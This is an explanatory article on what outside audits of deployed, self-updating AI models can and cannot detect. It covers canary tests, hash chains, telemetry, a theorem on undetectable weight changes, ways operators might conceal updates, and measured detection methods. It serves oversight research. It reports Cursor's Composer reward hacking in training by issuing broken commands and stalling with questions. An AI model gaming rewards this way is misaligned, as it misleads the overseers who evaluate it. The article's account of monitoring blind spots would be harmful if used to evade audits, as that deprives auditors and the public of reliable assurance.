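# What external audits of deployed AI models cannot see, and when weight inspection or design limits are needed

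## What does an outside auditor of a deployed model see?

In an external audit of an AI model, people who neither built the model nor run it check it against some standard, such as treating job applicants of different races alike or refusing to help with a cyberattack. How much they can establish depends heavily on their access. Some auditors can only send the model questions and read the answers, while others can study the numbers inside it.

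An audit also covers the model only as it was when tested. The operator may change it the following week, deliberately or through an unattended training process, and outsiders may not notice. Nagaraj (2026) argues in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* that no system of reports and outside tests can catch every such change, because some will always be too small for it to detect.

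### What can change after approval

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed arithmetic procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. A training process sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them to lower a measured error. Current models have between a billion and a trillion weights, according to Nagaraj. At each step of writing an answer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software around it usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities. An unchanged model can therefore give two different answers to the same question, which makes it harder to detect a change from outside.

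A persistent adaptation is a change to a deployed model that outlasts the interaction that caused it. Retraining overwrites the model's weights, and so does fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a narrower set of examples. With an adapter, developers keep the original weights fixed and train a small set of extra ones, so the product also uses weights that the auditor did not approve.

Other lasting changes don't alter the weights. An operator can edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each user's message. Software can also save notes from earlier conversations and feed them back to the model as text in later ones. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, shows how much changes outside the weights can affect what a system does. It cites Big Sleep, which joined a language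 model to a code browser and a debugger and became the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. A check confined to the weights would miss a rewritten system prompt. A test of the outputs could detect a change inside or outside the weights, but it would not show which had occurred.

### Products that learn from their users

Nagaraj is concerned above all with self-adapting models, whose weights keep moving while the public uses them. He writes one step of the process as

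W(t+1) = W(t) − η ∇L(W(t), B(t)) + ξ(t)

Here W(t) is the weights at step t, B(t) is the latest batch of data, and L is the error on that batch. ∇L is the direction in which the error rises fastest, so the minus sign moves the weights the opposite way. The step size is η, and ξ(t) is random noise. Ordinary training follows much the same formula, but in a self-adapting model the data come from live use, and the updated model goes straight back into use.

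The code editor Cursor is a well-documented commercial case. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts the suggestion with a keystroke or ignores it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company used those choices to train the model through online reinforcement learning, in which a deployed model receives a numerical reward for each action and training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. In a simplified version of the scheme, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for making no suggestion. Making a suggestion then has a positive average reward only if the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%, so the model learns to make no suggestion when the chance is lower. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and the company needed 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a checkpoint (a saved version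 of the weights) and collect the data for the next. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

In March 2026 Cursor reported the same approach for Composer, a larger model that edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. In each cycle, the company gathers billions of tokens from user sessions, adjusts all the weights, runs the new version through its own test suites and releases it if nothing has got significantly worse. At that pace, Cursor would release about 1,750 versions a year, and an annual audit would examine one of them.

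Composer picked up two unwelcome habits during training. The engineers had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools, so these examples carried no penalty. The model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues caught the second habit when monitoring showed a falling rate of edits, and they changed the reward. The release tests had evidently failed to stop it. The engineers could also examine the production data and the reward formula, which an outside auditor would normally not have. All of this is the company's own account, though a company has little reason to invent faults in its product.

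Live updating of this kind still seems to be uncommon. Jain calls the approach "unusual" and contrasts it with providers that release a named model every few months. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), by developers of reinforcement-learning software, presents Tab as the first successful case in a production service. In June 2026 Goemans and colleagues described current language models as "largely static" and gave catastrophic forgetting as a technical reason, meaning that a model tends to get worse at old tasks when it learns new ones. None of these sources offers a count, so these are informed impressions. Even without continual learning, one unannounced fine-tuning run between two audits would create the same difficulty for an auditor.

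### Five kinds of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort auditors' access with terms from software testing. With the operator's own reports put first, their scheme gives five kinds:

| Access | What reaches the auditor | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator reports | Logs, measurements and statements from the operator | Follow trends and look for inconsistencies |
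| Outputs only (black-box) | Answers to the auditor's own inputs | Run test sets; search for inputs that cause failures |
| Outputs with token probabilities (a form of grey-box) | The answers, plus the probability of each candidate token | Measure small shifts directly; search for failures more efficiently |
| Weights, activations and gradients (white-box) | The inside of the model, with permission to experiment on it | Study how an answer comes about; fine-tune the model to bring out dormant abilities |
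| Training data and records (outside-the-box) | Data, code, documentation, internal test results | Trace a fault to its origin; aim tests better |

Activations are the intermediate values that a model computes on its way to an answer. Gradients measure how much a result would change if each weight changed slightly. The last row is separate from the others, because training records alone do not let an auditor query the model, and white-box access does not reveal what data went into it. An invasive inspection is an audit that uses white-box access, often with data and records as well. Casper and colleagues also describe a compromise, "de facto white-box" access, under which auditors may run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights. As far as the public knew at the start of 2024, outside auditors of the leading proprietary models had worked with black-box access and a limited set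 of documents.

A disclosure regime is a set of rules on what an operator must report or let outsiders test, without opening the model. It can draw on the first three rows of the table. The reporting rules rely on telemetry, the measurements and logs about a running model that its operator sends to an auditor. Nagaraj proposes a telemetry packet containing a measure of how far the model's behaviour has moved, a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, and the time. To limit the volume of data, the operator would send a packet only when behaviour had moved by more than a set amount since the last one.

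Under that rule, an operator whose model never changes sends no packets, but neither does one who conceals every change. Nagaraj therefore treats an unusually long silence as a warning sign. He also sees a clear motive for firms to conceal material changes if reporting one means halting the model for a fresh review.

The testing half uses a canary set, which is a secret, fixed set of test inputs whose approved outputs the auditor has on record. The auditor periodically runs these inputs through the live model and checks for differences from the approved outputs. In the part of his design that assumes an honest operator, Nagaraj lets the firm and its validator hold such a set jointly. Secrecy becomes important once the operator's honesty is in doubt. Casper and colleagues point out that developers who know the tests can adjust the model's answers on those cases and leave the underlying flaw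 in place. A language model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to test, so even a secret set is a tiny sample, and auditors have to guess which inputs will be revealing.

### Putting a number on a difference

Auditors need a way to express how far the live outputs lie from the approved ones. Nagaraj uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For an approved distribution P and a current distribution Q over the possible answers y,

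D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

Suppose a canary question has two possible answers, yes and no. The approved model answered yes with probability 0.9 and no with probability 0.1, and the live model now gives 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence from the approved model to the live one is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or 0.106 − 0.069, which is about 0.037 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). It measures how strongly, on average, one answer drawn from the approved model's distribution counts as evidence against the live model's. It is zero only when the two distributions are equal. It also depends on their order, and is about 0.044 nats from the live model to the approved one.

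Small shifts produce very small divergences. If the live model had moved only to (0.89, 0.11), a tenth of the way to (0.8, 0.2), the divergence would be about 0.0005 nats, roughly seventy times smaller. An auditor who receives token probabilities can, at least in principle, see such a shift directly. An auditor who sees only outputs has to ask the question many times and count the answers. In a hundred tries, the approved model would answer yes about 90 times, give or take 3. A live model at 0.8 would answer yes about 80 times, give or take 4, so the auditor would usually notice the difference. A live model at 0.89 would answer yes about 89 times, which is well within the approved model's normal variation.

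Nagaraj rejects the distance the weights have moved as the main measure of change, because outputs are sensitive to some directions of movement and barely affected by others. A small change in the weights may therefore alter the outputs more than a large one. He also keeps a running total of the divergences between successive versions. He recommends reading this total as a record of activity and warns against treating it as a distance from the approved version, because a model that drifts away and then returns to where it began will have a large total but no net change.

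### What approval on a single date takes for granted

US bank supervisors have long asked banks to validate a model and then monitor it in use. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, set out this approach in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7. The guidance covers the quantitative models that banks use to price loans or measure risk. The agencies asked for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people with enough influence to get a model changed. They also asked banks to test a model during development and keep assessing its performance as conditions and uses changed. Banks fitted generative AI into the same sequence when they adopted it. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from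 Wells Fargo, describes testing by the developers, independent validation, approval, and then periodic monitoring.

Nagaraj finds that this tradition assumes, without stating it, that the model in production is the one somebody validated. Monitoring checks whether the world has changed in ways the model doesn't reflect. If the model changes too, the last validation describes a model that no longer exists. He calls the gap between that validation and the model's present state the "Continuous Validation Gap".

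On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions with some independence) as "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves each bank to decide on suitable controls. For the conventional models the guidance covers, the agencies will not issue supervisory criticism for non-compliance alone. Nagaraj, who published in August, is therefore applying principles from bank guidance to systems that the current version excludes.

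His premise also needs a slight correction, because the agencies allow for models that change. Under the new text, validation generally comes before first use, but its timing may depend on the "frequency and scope of model changes". The agencies assume that the bank knows when a model has changed, which is fair for a model it built but less so for one it rents. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that vendors may withhold code, data and methodology, and a bank without these is itself an outside auditor.

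In April the OCC announced a joint request for information on banks' use of generative AI, and on 4 November the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its examiners on "Super Intelligence", its new name for AI. The framework has sixteen components, including performance monitoring, testing and auditability, and controls could tighten as the consequences of a failure grow. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* mentions records good enough to reconstruct an AI system's significant actions, and adds that the framework creates no new requirements. The law firm Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) remarks on the permissive wording, which lists what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. Neither the April guidance nor the November framework requires a bank to show that the generative model it is running is still the one it approved.

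An auditor in this position may still have a good deal of evidence: telemetry that arrives on time, canary answers that match the record to within ordinary randomness, and an operator's report of no changes. If every report and test looks normal, can the auditor conclude that the model has not changed, or only that it has not changed enough to show up on the inputs tested?

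## Why can no disclosure regime rule out a small, lasting change?

An auditor whose reports and tests all look normal can conclude only that the model has not changed by more than the tests can detect. Nagaraj argues that stricter disclosure rules would not alter this. He designs a regime far more demanding than the banking guidance and works out which changes could still go undetected. The regime relies on the operator's reports and the auditor's own tests. An operator with something to hide could falsify the reports. The tests don't depend on the operator's honesty, but they examine the model's outputs, which barely change when the weights change slightly.

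### The regime

The regime begins with a record of every version of the model. After each update, software inside the operator's training system computes a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes completely if even one bit of its input changes. The input is the new weights, a hash of the data that produced them, and the previous code. Because each code depends on the one before, an auditor who holds the latest code could detect a change to any earlier version, since the recomputed code would no longer match. Nagaraj tested this on a record of ten updates by altering the third version of the weights by 0.01 after the fact. All eight codes from the third to the tenth changed.

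Telemetry packets go out only when the model's outputs on a fixed reference set have moved past a trigger level. In a simulation of 500 updates with the trigger at 0.005 nats, a slow learner sent 29 packets, or about one every 17 updates, and a fast learner sent 128. An auditor can use rates like these to judge how long a silence is normal. The full packet contains the latest code in the chain, the total divergence so far, the level of a running alarm, the distance of the weights from the approved region, a running total of the random part of the weights' movement, and the time.

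The alarm is a cumulative-sum or CUSUM test, which factories have long used to spot a machine going slowly out of adjustment. It keeps a score:

C(t) = max( 0, C(t−1) + D(t) − κ )

D(t) is the divergence between one version of the model and the next, and κ is an allowance for normal learning. Steps smaller than the allowance lower the score towards zero, while a run of larger steps raises it until it crosses a level that triggers a review. The review may be a day of trials alongside the live service or, if the score crosses a higher level, sign-off by a person. Nagaraj set the allowance at about 0.00005 nats and the alarm level at 0.005. In 150 simulated runs of 5,000 honest updates each, the alarm never went off. When he added a steady hidden drift from step 50, it went off seven steps later for the smallest drift he tried and immediately for the largest. But a detector that tolerates normal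 learning must also tolerate any other change that is equally small.

All of this assumes that the operator runs the software honestly, which the auditor checks with a secret set of canaries. For each canary, the auditor computes the divergence between the approved output probabilities and the current ones, then adds up the results. A total above the noise means that the model has changed, regardless of what the packets contain. This calculation requires token probabilities. Nagaraj considers the guarantee void if the operator learns even some of the canaries, so he wants the auditor to keep them on a protected system and replace them regularly.

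He then describes six general strategies an operator might use to hide updates. He offers remedies for four, some of which also need secure hardware. He tried statistical tests for the other two and reports that they didn't work. He attributes both failures to a more general limit on what an auditor can learn from outside.

### A ball of invisible changes

The formal version of that limit is Theorem 13.3, which concerns the canary test. Let W be the current list of weights and ΔW a change to it. The size of the change, ‖ΔW‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual weights. Write g(ΔW) for the divergence between the outputs before and after the change, as measured on the canaries. The auditor notices the change only if g exceeds the detection threshold δ, the smallest difference that the test can tell from ordinary noise. The undetectable changes are therefore

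U(δ) = { ΔW : g(ΔW) ≤ δ }

The theorem is that for any δ above zero, U(δ) contains every change below a certain size, in every direction. The proof is short:

1. Output probabilities vary continuously with the weights. The model computes a score for each possible output by arithmetic without jumps, and a final step, softmax, turns the scores into probabilities.
2. Softmax gives every possible output a probability above zero. The formula for the divergence divides by the current probability, and since this is never zero, the divergence also varies continuously with the weights.
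3. If nothing changes, the two sets of outputs are equal, so g(0) = 0.
4. By the definition of continuity, there is then some distance r, greater than zero, such that every change smaller than r keeps g below δ.

These changes fill a ball of radius r around the current weights, and the auditor sees nothing while the model stays inside it.

Suppose, for example, that a model has a single weight, w, and answers yes with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)) and no otherwise. When w is about 2.197, the probability of yes is 0.9, as in the earlier example of a canary question. If δ is 0.001 nats, w can move by 0.14 in either direction without crossing the threshold, so the probability of yes can be anywhere from 0.887 to 0.912. Lowering δ a hundredfold shrinks the permitted movement only about tenfold, to roughly 0.015. More canaries and more precise measurements make the ball smaller, but no finite improvement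 reduces it to a point.

Continuity is a mild assumption, though real models don't satisfy it perfectly. Many current models pass each token through only a few of their internal sub-networks, and the output can jump where a tiny change in the weights changes which sub-networks are used. The proof still works unless the model's weights lie exactly on such a boundary. Computers also store weights with limited precision, so a very small ball might contain no other storable version of the model. But in a model with billions of weights, changing one weight by the smallest possible step will usually leave the outputs almost the same, so rounding is unlikely to help the auditor.

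The argument depends on δ being greater than zero. If the same weights always gave exactly the same probabilities, and the auditor could read those probabilities exactly, any difference would prove a change, and only changes that left every canary answer untouched would escape detection. In practice, the same model can give slightly different probabilities on different hardware, and the auditor has to allow for that. An auditor who sees only text has an even higher threshold.

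How much the theorem matters depends on what the audit has to establish. For conventional models, the Federal Reserve's current guidance has banks consider adjustments when performance "deviates meaningfully from expectations". An output test with a small blind spot may be good enough for that, but it isn't enough to certify that the model in use is exactly the approved one.

### How big is the ball?

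Nagaraj proves that the ball exists, and he doesn't work out its size. For small changes there is a standard approximation that shows what the size depends on. The divergence is zero when nothing changes and can never be negative, so its graph has the shape of the bottom of a bowl. For a change of size s in a given direction,

g ≈ ½ F s²

F is the Fisher information in that direction, which measures how strongly the outputs respond to the weights. Setting g equal to δ shows that the largest undetected change has a size of about √(2δ/F), so an auditor needs a threshold four times lower to catch changes half as large. Calculating F requires the gradients of the output probabilities with respect to the weights. An outside auditor doesn't have these, and so can know that the test misses some changes without being able to calculate how large they can be in the weights.

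The calculation is easy in a simulated example. Nagaraj uses a classifier that takes eight numbers as input and assigns probabilities to three classes, so it has 24 weights. In study B5, he picks 20 random directions at right angles to the gradient of the model's error, moves the weights a fixed distance along each, and measures the divergence on 80 test inputs. He counts a change as undetected if the divergence is below 0.001 nats.

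| Size of the change | Mean divergence (nats) | Undetected | Divergence ÷ size² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00011 | 20 of 20 | 1.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.0026 | 0 of 20 | 1.0 |
| 0.10 | 0.011 | 0 of 20 | 1.1 |
| 0.20 | 0.042 | 0 of 20 | 1.1 |

The last column, calculated from the others, is nearly constant, as the approximation predicts. The divergence is about 1.1 times the square of the change's size, so it reaches the threshold of 0.001 at a size of about 0.03. This detection floor lies between the two smallest sizes he tried.

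The floor also depends on the direction of the change. In a separate study of the same kind of classifier, a change of size 0.1 produced a divergence of 0.0194 nats along the gradient and 0.0085 nats at right angles to it. At the same threshold, the floor would be about 0.023 along the gradient and 0.034 at right angles to it, so a 2.3-fold difference in divergence corresponds to only a 1.5-fold difference in the floor.

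The choice of threshold makes a much greater difference. In study B1, Nagaraj derives the threshold from simulated noise instead of picking a round number. He adds small random errors, with a standard deviation of 0.0002, to every weight and measures how much the outputs on 40 canaries vary without any training. Repeating this 1,000 times gives a threshold of about 0.000001 nats, a thousandth of the one in B5. He then trains the model for 30 steps at each of five learning rates (the size of each training step). The test detects all five versions, and even the slightest training gives a divergence 28 times the threshold.

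A threshold of 0.000001 would put the floor near 0.001 for the changes in B5. The test would then have detected all 20 of the changes it missed at size 0.01, since their divergences were around a hundred times that threshold. The comparison is rough, because the two studies use different input sets and the formula in B1 adds up the divergence over the inputs. The figure is still plausible, because random errors of 0.0002 in each of 24 weights amount to a total change of about 0.001, so the floor is about the size of the noise he added. The test missed all 20 changes because of the threshold he chose, so the result is little evidence of how sensitive a good test could be.

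### A maximum that can be infinite

Nagaraj wants one number for how much can go unseen. He defines it as the largest undetectable change:

ε*(δ) = sup { ‖ΔW‖ : ΔW in U(δ) }

Here sup, the least upper bound, is in effect the maximum. The definition fails in his own example. The classifier computes a score for each of the three classes, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that depend only on the differences between them. Adding the same amount to all three scores therefore doesn't change the probabilities. The 24 weights can be changed in eight independent directions that have this effect, and by any amount, without altering any output. U(δ) therefore contains changes of unlimited size, so ε* is infinite for every δ. Large language models usually end in the same softmax step, and their weights can be changed in the same way without affecting the outputs.

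He notices these directions and correctly calls them harmless, since a model that moves along them behaves exactly as before. But he doesn't apply this point to ε*. He says ε* shrinks when the test improves, which is false for this classifier, and he later treats it as a cap on hidden drift when he works out how often someone should inspect the weights.

His proof does support a different number, the radius of the largest ball that fits entirely inside U(δ). This radius is finite whenever the test can detect anything, and it shrinks or stays the same as δ falls. Every change smaller than the radius goes undetected, but a larger change may also go undetected if it lies in a direction to which the canaries don't respond. The theorem therefore gives a lower bound, but no upper bound, on the size of the largest change the test can miss.

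One could avoid the difficulty by measuring change in outputs instead of weights. By definition, an undetected change has moved the canary outputs by no more than δ. But the same is true of any test, and this limit doesn't cover untested inputs, where a large change might go unseen. The approach does fit better with Nagaraj's own preference for measuring outputs.

### Counting bits is not enough

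Beside the theorem, Nagaraj gives a more intuitive argument about quantities of information. An auditor receives a few numbers per packet and a limited set of canary answers, which carry far less information than a large model's weights. For a rough sense of scale, a billion weights at 16 bits each make 16 billion bits. Suppose that the auditor asks 1,000 questions, and that each answer runs to 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. Each token carries at most 17 bits, so all the answers together carry at most 8.5 million, nearly 2,000 times fewer than the weights. In the notation of information theory,

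I(W; O) < H(W)

where H(W) is the information needed to specify the weights and I(W; O) is the part of it that the observations O provide. Some of the information about the weights must remain out of the auditor's reach.

He presents this as a heuristic and explains why it is not a proof. One technical problem is that he treats weights as continuous quantities, and the entropy of a continuous quantity does not count bits. It can be negative, and it changes with the units of measurement. The comparison makes sense only after someone fixes a precision for the weights, such as the 16 bits in the example above, and checks that the argument still holds at that precision.

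His other objection is stronger. The observations could fail to determine the weights exactly and still reveal a particular change, because detecting a change takes far less information than reconstructing the weights. The hash in his own regime is an example. It has only 256 bits, a tiny fraction of the information in the weights, so nobody could reconstruct a model from it, but it reveals practically any change to any weight.

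The argument also depends on the weights greatly outnumbering the observations. The simulated classifier has only 24 weights, and 80 inputs with two free probabilities each give 160 numbers, more than enough to determine those weights except along the harmless directions. The same could happen with a real product if the operator updates only a small adapter and keeps the rest of the model fixed. Theorem 13.3 holds for any number of weights and doesn't depend on the bit count.

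### Finding a slow drift in noisy learning

Suppose the operator honestly sent the auditor a reading of the weights after every update. If the model was meant to stay frozen, the first reading that differed would show that it had changed. A model that is allowed to learn is harder to judge because its weights change all the time, and the auditor has to decide whether those changes include a small, steady push that nobody declared.

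Nagaraj models the weights as a diffusion, the kind of random process that physicists use for a particle jostled by its surroundings. For a single weight,

dW = μ dt + σ dB

where μ is the steady drift per unit of time, σ is the strength of the noise and B is pure random motion. After a time T, the drift has moved the weight by μT, while the noise has typically moved it by σ√T in one direction or the other. The ratio of signal to noise is μ√T/σ, so the time needed to see the drift grows as

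T ~ σ²/μ²

If the noise is 1 unit in a day and the drift is 0.1 units a day, the accumulated drift takes 100 days to match the typical accumulated noise and 400 days to reach twice that noise. With half the drift, the same degree of confidence would take 1,600 days.

More frequent readings don't shorten the wait. When the auditor adds up the movements between successive readings, the intermediate readings cancel, leaving only the difference between the last reading and the first. The best estimate of the drift is that difference divided by the elapsed time T, and its variance is σ²/T however many readings the auditor takes. Frequent readings do give a very good estimate of σ, the strength of the noise, but the auditor is trying to measure the drift.

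In study B2, Nagaraj tested an apparent way round this. He divided the sum of the absolute sizes of all the small movements by the square root of the sum of their squares, and looked for an effect of drift in the ratio. He simulated paths over one unit of time with σ = 1, some with no drift and some with a strong drift of 5. The ratio was 25.3 in both cases with 1,000 readings and 225.7 in both with 80,000. It grows with the square root of the number of readings, regardless of the drift. At 1,000 readings, the noise in a single interval is typically about 0.03 and the drift adds 0.005. At 80,000, the noise is about 0.0035 and the drift adds 0.00006, so the drift is even harder to make out in each interval.

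By itself, the study shows only that one bad statistic missed the drift, not that drift is invisible. Subtracting the start of each path from its end would have exposed the drift in this simulation. Paths with drift ended about five standard deviations from where they began, compared with 0.8 for the others, which is what chance alone produces. The general limit comes from the variance, σ²/T, and applies to drifts much weaker than the one he simulated.

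The result applies to real models only as far as their weights behave like a diffusion. In *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance*, a companion preprint about several models that learn together, Nagaraj (2026) declines to defend reading W as a model's full list of weights. The formulas contain no term for the model's error on its task, only a force that pulls the weights towards a fixed point. Read literally, that point is a model with every weight at zero, which Nagaraj describes as destroyed. He suggests that W should stand for something smaller, such as an adapter's weights or a summary statistic that the operator has declared. He doesn't test whether any of these moves like a diffusion, and the preprint's simulations run the equations directly, without any trained network. Theorem 13.3 doesn't share this weakness, because it makes no assumption about how the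 weights move.

### Reports that don't pass through the outputs

The theorem covers tests on outputs, but a disclosure regime also includes reports, and some of these have no comparable minimum size of change that they can detect. The chain of hashes exposed a change of 0.01 to an old version of the weights, while the canaries in study B5 missed every change of that size. An auditor who could be certain that a hash came from the weights now in public use would catch even the smallest undeclared change. But the operator computes the hash, and an ordinary hash does not prove which model produced a given answer. Secure hardware might provide that proof.

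Some other kinds of report also don't rely on the model's outputs. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Tajdari (2026) investigates whether signals from graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, can reveal that training is under way. The signals reflect physical effects of the computation and don't expose the weights or the data. Tajdari tests the method over five rounds against attempts to defeat it. The floor in Theorem 13.3 does not apply to this method, regardless of its accuracy, because it looks for training itself, not a difference in the answers.

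Nagaraj's conclusion that no disclosure regime, however well designed, can rule out a small, lasting change therefore goes further than his theorem. The theorem and the possibility of false reports together support only the claim that a regime can't rule out such a change if it relies solely on output tests and on reports that the operator could falsify. Most outside auditors still have only this kind of evidence. Extending the conclusion to a regime with a fingerprint that the operator can't falsify would need a separate argument.

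### The standing of the paper

A reader can check the proof's four steps in a few minutes, so accepting it takes little trust in the author. The rest of the paper calls for more care. IDEAS, an index of economics research, lists it as a preprint by Nagaraj alone, revised in the month it appeared, and shows no works that cite it. The news page of zkSecurity, a cryptography company, gave it one line in a list of links. No published reply seems to exist yet.

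The paper has some inconsistencies that a referee would catch. The body text puts the CUSUM alarm shortly after step 50, but the caption of the matching figure puts it at step 1. A later discussion gives a tenfold difference in how much equally large weight changes affect outputs, but the study it refers to found a factor of 2.3. But the paper is unusually open about its own errors. It reports that an earlier draft of B5 had 4 of 20 changes escaping at size 0.05, when the correct number is zero, and that the identical ratios in B2 were at first misread as a minor detail rather than a sign that the test didn't work.

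He also says that the simulations check whether the formulas hold in a controlled setting, using concealment strategies he programmed himself rather than the best that a determined operator might find. The simulated classifier has 24 weights, and the auditor can read its probabilities exactly. A commercial language model has billions of weights, runs on hardware that introduces variation, and often returns only text, so δ for such a service has to come from experiments on real models.

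## How small a change can outside tests detect in practice?

According to Nagaraj's theorem, every output test misses some changes to the weights, but how large the missed changes can be depends on the test. Researchers have measured this on open models, whose weights anyone can download. They alter a copy by a known amount and check whether a test can distinguish it from the original. The most sensitive tests can often detect a single step of fine-tuning. A year of monitoring costs about two dollars or less per service.

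An auditor can't get the same assurance from what companies publish. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documents of nine developers that sell access to their own models and seven companies that host models, mostly other companies'. None of the sixteen gave outsiders a way to verify that the model in service is the one tested in the published safety evaluation. All nine developers offer dated or numbered versions, but only two publish a central list of which version each general model name currently refers to. DeepSeek, for example, has used the name deepseek-chat for several successive versions since May 2024.

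### Comparing samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, assume that the auditor sees only text. The auditor has a sample of answers from the approved model and asks whether the live service's answers could have come from the same distribution. The test has five steps:

1. Choose a set of prompts. In the main experiments these were 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, which the model had to continue.
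2. Collect about ten continuations per prompt from the approved model and ten from the live service, each up to 50 tokens long.
3. Take pairs of continuations of the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token.
4. Add the average match among the approved answers to the average match among the live ones, and subtract twice the average match between the two groups.
5. Repeat the calculation on pairs of samples that both come from the approved model, and raise an alarm if the live result is larger than 95% of these.

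If the two models are the same, answers match as often between the groups as within them, and step 4 gives roughly zero. Suppose instead that the approved model answers yes to a canary question with probability 0.9 and the live model with probability 0.8. Two approved answers match 82% of the time, two live answers match 68% of the time, and an approved answer matches a live one 74% of the time, so the result is 0.82 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.74 = 0.02. If the live model's probability were 0.89, the result would be 0.0002, a hundred times smaller and much harder to distinguish from chance.

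Gao and colleagues tried the test on models with a watermark (a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made) and on quantized models, whose weights are stored at lower precision to save money. The median chance of detection was 77.4%. But most APIs return text without marking where each token begins, so the researchers also ran the test on individual characters. That version detected a 4-bit copy of one of Meta's Llama models every time, but an 8-bit copy only 7% of the time, barely more than the 5% expected from false alarms.

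Fine-tuning was easier to detect. After 42 training steps on a set of 1,000 examples, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. This helps auditors, who have to guess which prompts will reveal a change. But because the test compares answers position by position, it would miss a change that altered which words occur together but left the frequency of each token at each position the same.

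### Reading the token probabilities

Some APIs also return the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, so the auditor does not have to estimate them by counting. But these values fluctuate even when the model stays the same. A server processes each request in a batch with other customers' requests, which slightly alters the arithmetic, and successive requests may go to different chips. Testing whether the values are exactly equal would therefore raise constant false alarms.

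Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, deal with the fluctuations by averaging. Their method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log probabilities of the top 5 to 20 candidates. The auditor does this N times at approval and N times later, then computes

S = (1/m) Σ | a(i) − b(i) |

Here a(i) is the average log probability of token i in the earlier readings, b(i) is its average in the later ones, and m is the number of different tokens that appeared. If a token is missing from the top candidates in one reading, the auditor uses the lowest log probability in that reading for it.

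The auditor then uses a permutation test to check whether S is too large to be chance. The auditor pools all the readings, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of N and recomputes S. If the model hasn't changed, the true split into earlier and later readings is no different from a random one. If only 1% of the random splits give an S at least as large as the original, the auditor has good reason to believe something changed.

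The main limitation is access. Of 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, 164 (23%) returned log probabilities. Providers can also remove features the method relies on. Within one hour on 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which rules out the one-token request there. Contracts may be another obstacle, since Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could discourage outside evaluation.

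### Measuring sensitivity with TinyChange

To compare tests fairly, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark of slightly altered models. They made 58 variants of each of five open models, which had between 0.5 and 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned some variants for 1 to 512 steps, with one conversation per step, updating either all the weights or an adapter. In others they deleted a fraction of the weights, from about a thousandth upwards, or added random noise to every weight. The fine-tuning data came from real conversations with GPT-4, which resemble what the models already produce, so the change is hard to notice.

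Each test gives a score, and the auditor must decide how high a score should trigger an alarm. A lower threshold catches more changes but causes more false alarms. The area under the curve (AUC) measures performance across all possible thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen altered model scores higher than a randomly chosen unaltered one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. If three altered models score 3, 5 and 8 and three unaltered ones score 1, 2 and 4, the altered model scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.89.

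| Method | AUC on TinyChange (95% interval) | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. Log-probability tracking clearly detects changes better than equality testing and costs less. Its lead in detection over the algebra questions is less certain because the intervals overlap, but it costs over 2,000 times less. Equality testing's results also depend on its settings. In later work by some of the same researchers, using different models and changes, a version of equality testing that always took the most likely token reached 0.88 for $67 a year.

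The averages combine large changes with tiny ones. If an AUC of 0.9 counts as good detection, equality testing worked only when half the weights were deleted, the algebra questions worked when a sixteenth were deleted, and log-probability tracking worked when a thousandth or less were deleted. Log-probability tracking could also detect one step of fine-tuning on a single conversation. Cursor's five-hour training cycles for Composer use billions of tokens, so an ordinary commercial update is probably far larger than the smallest change this method can detect.

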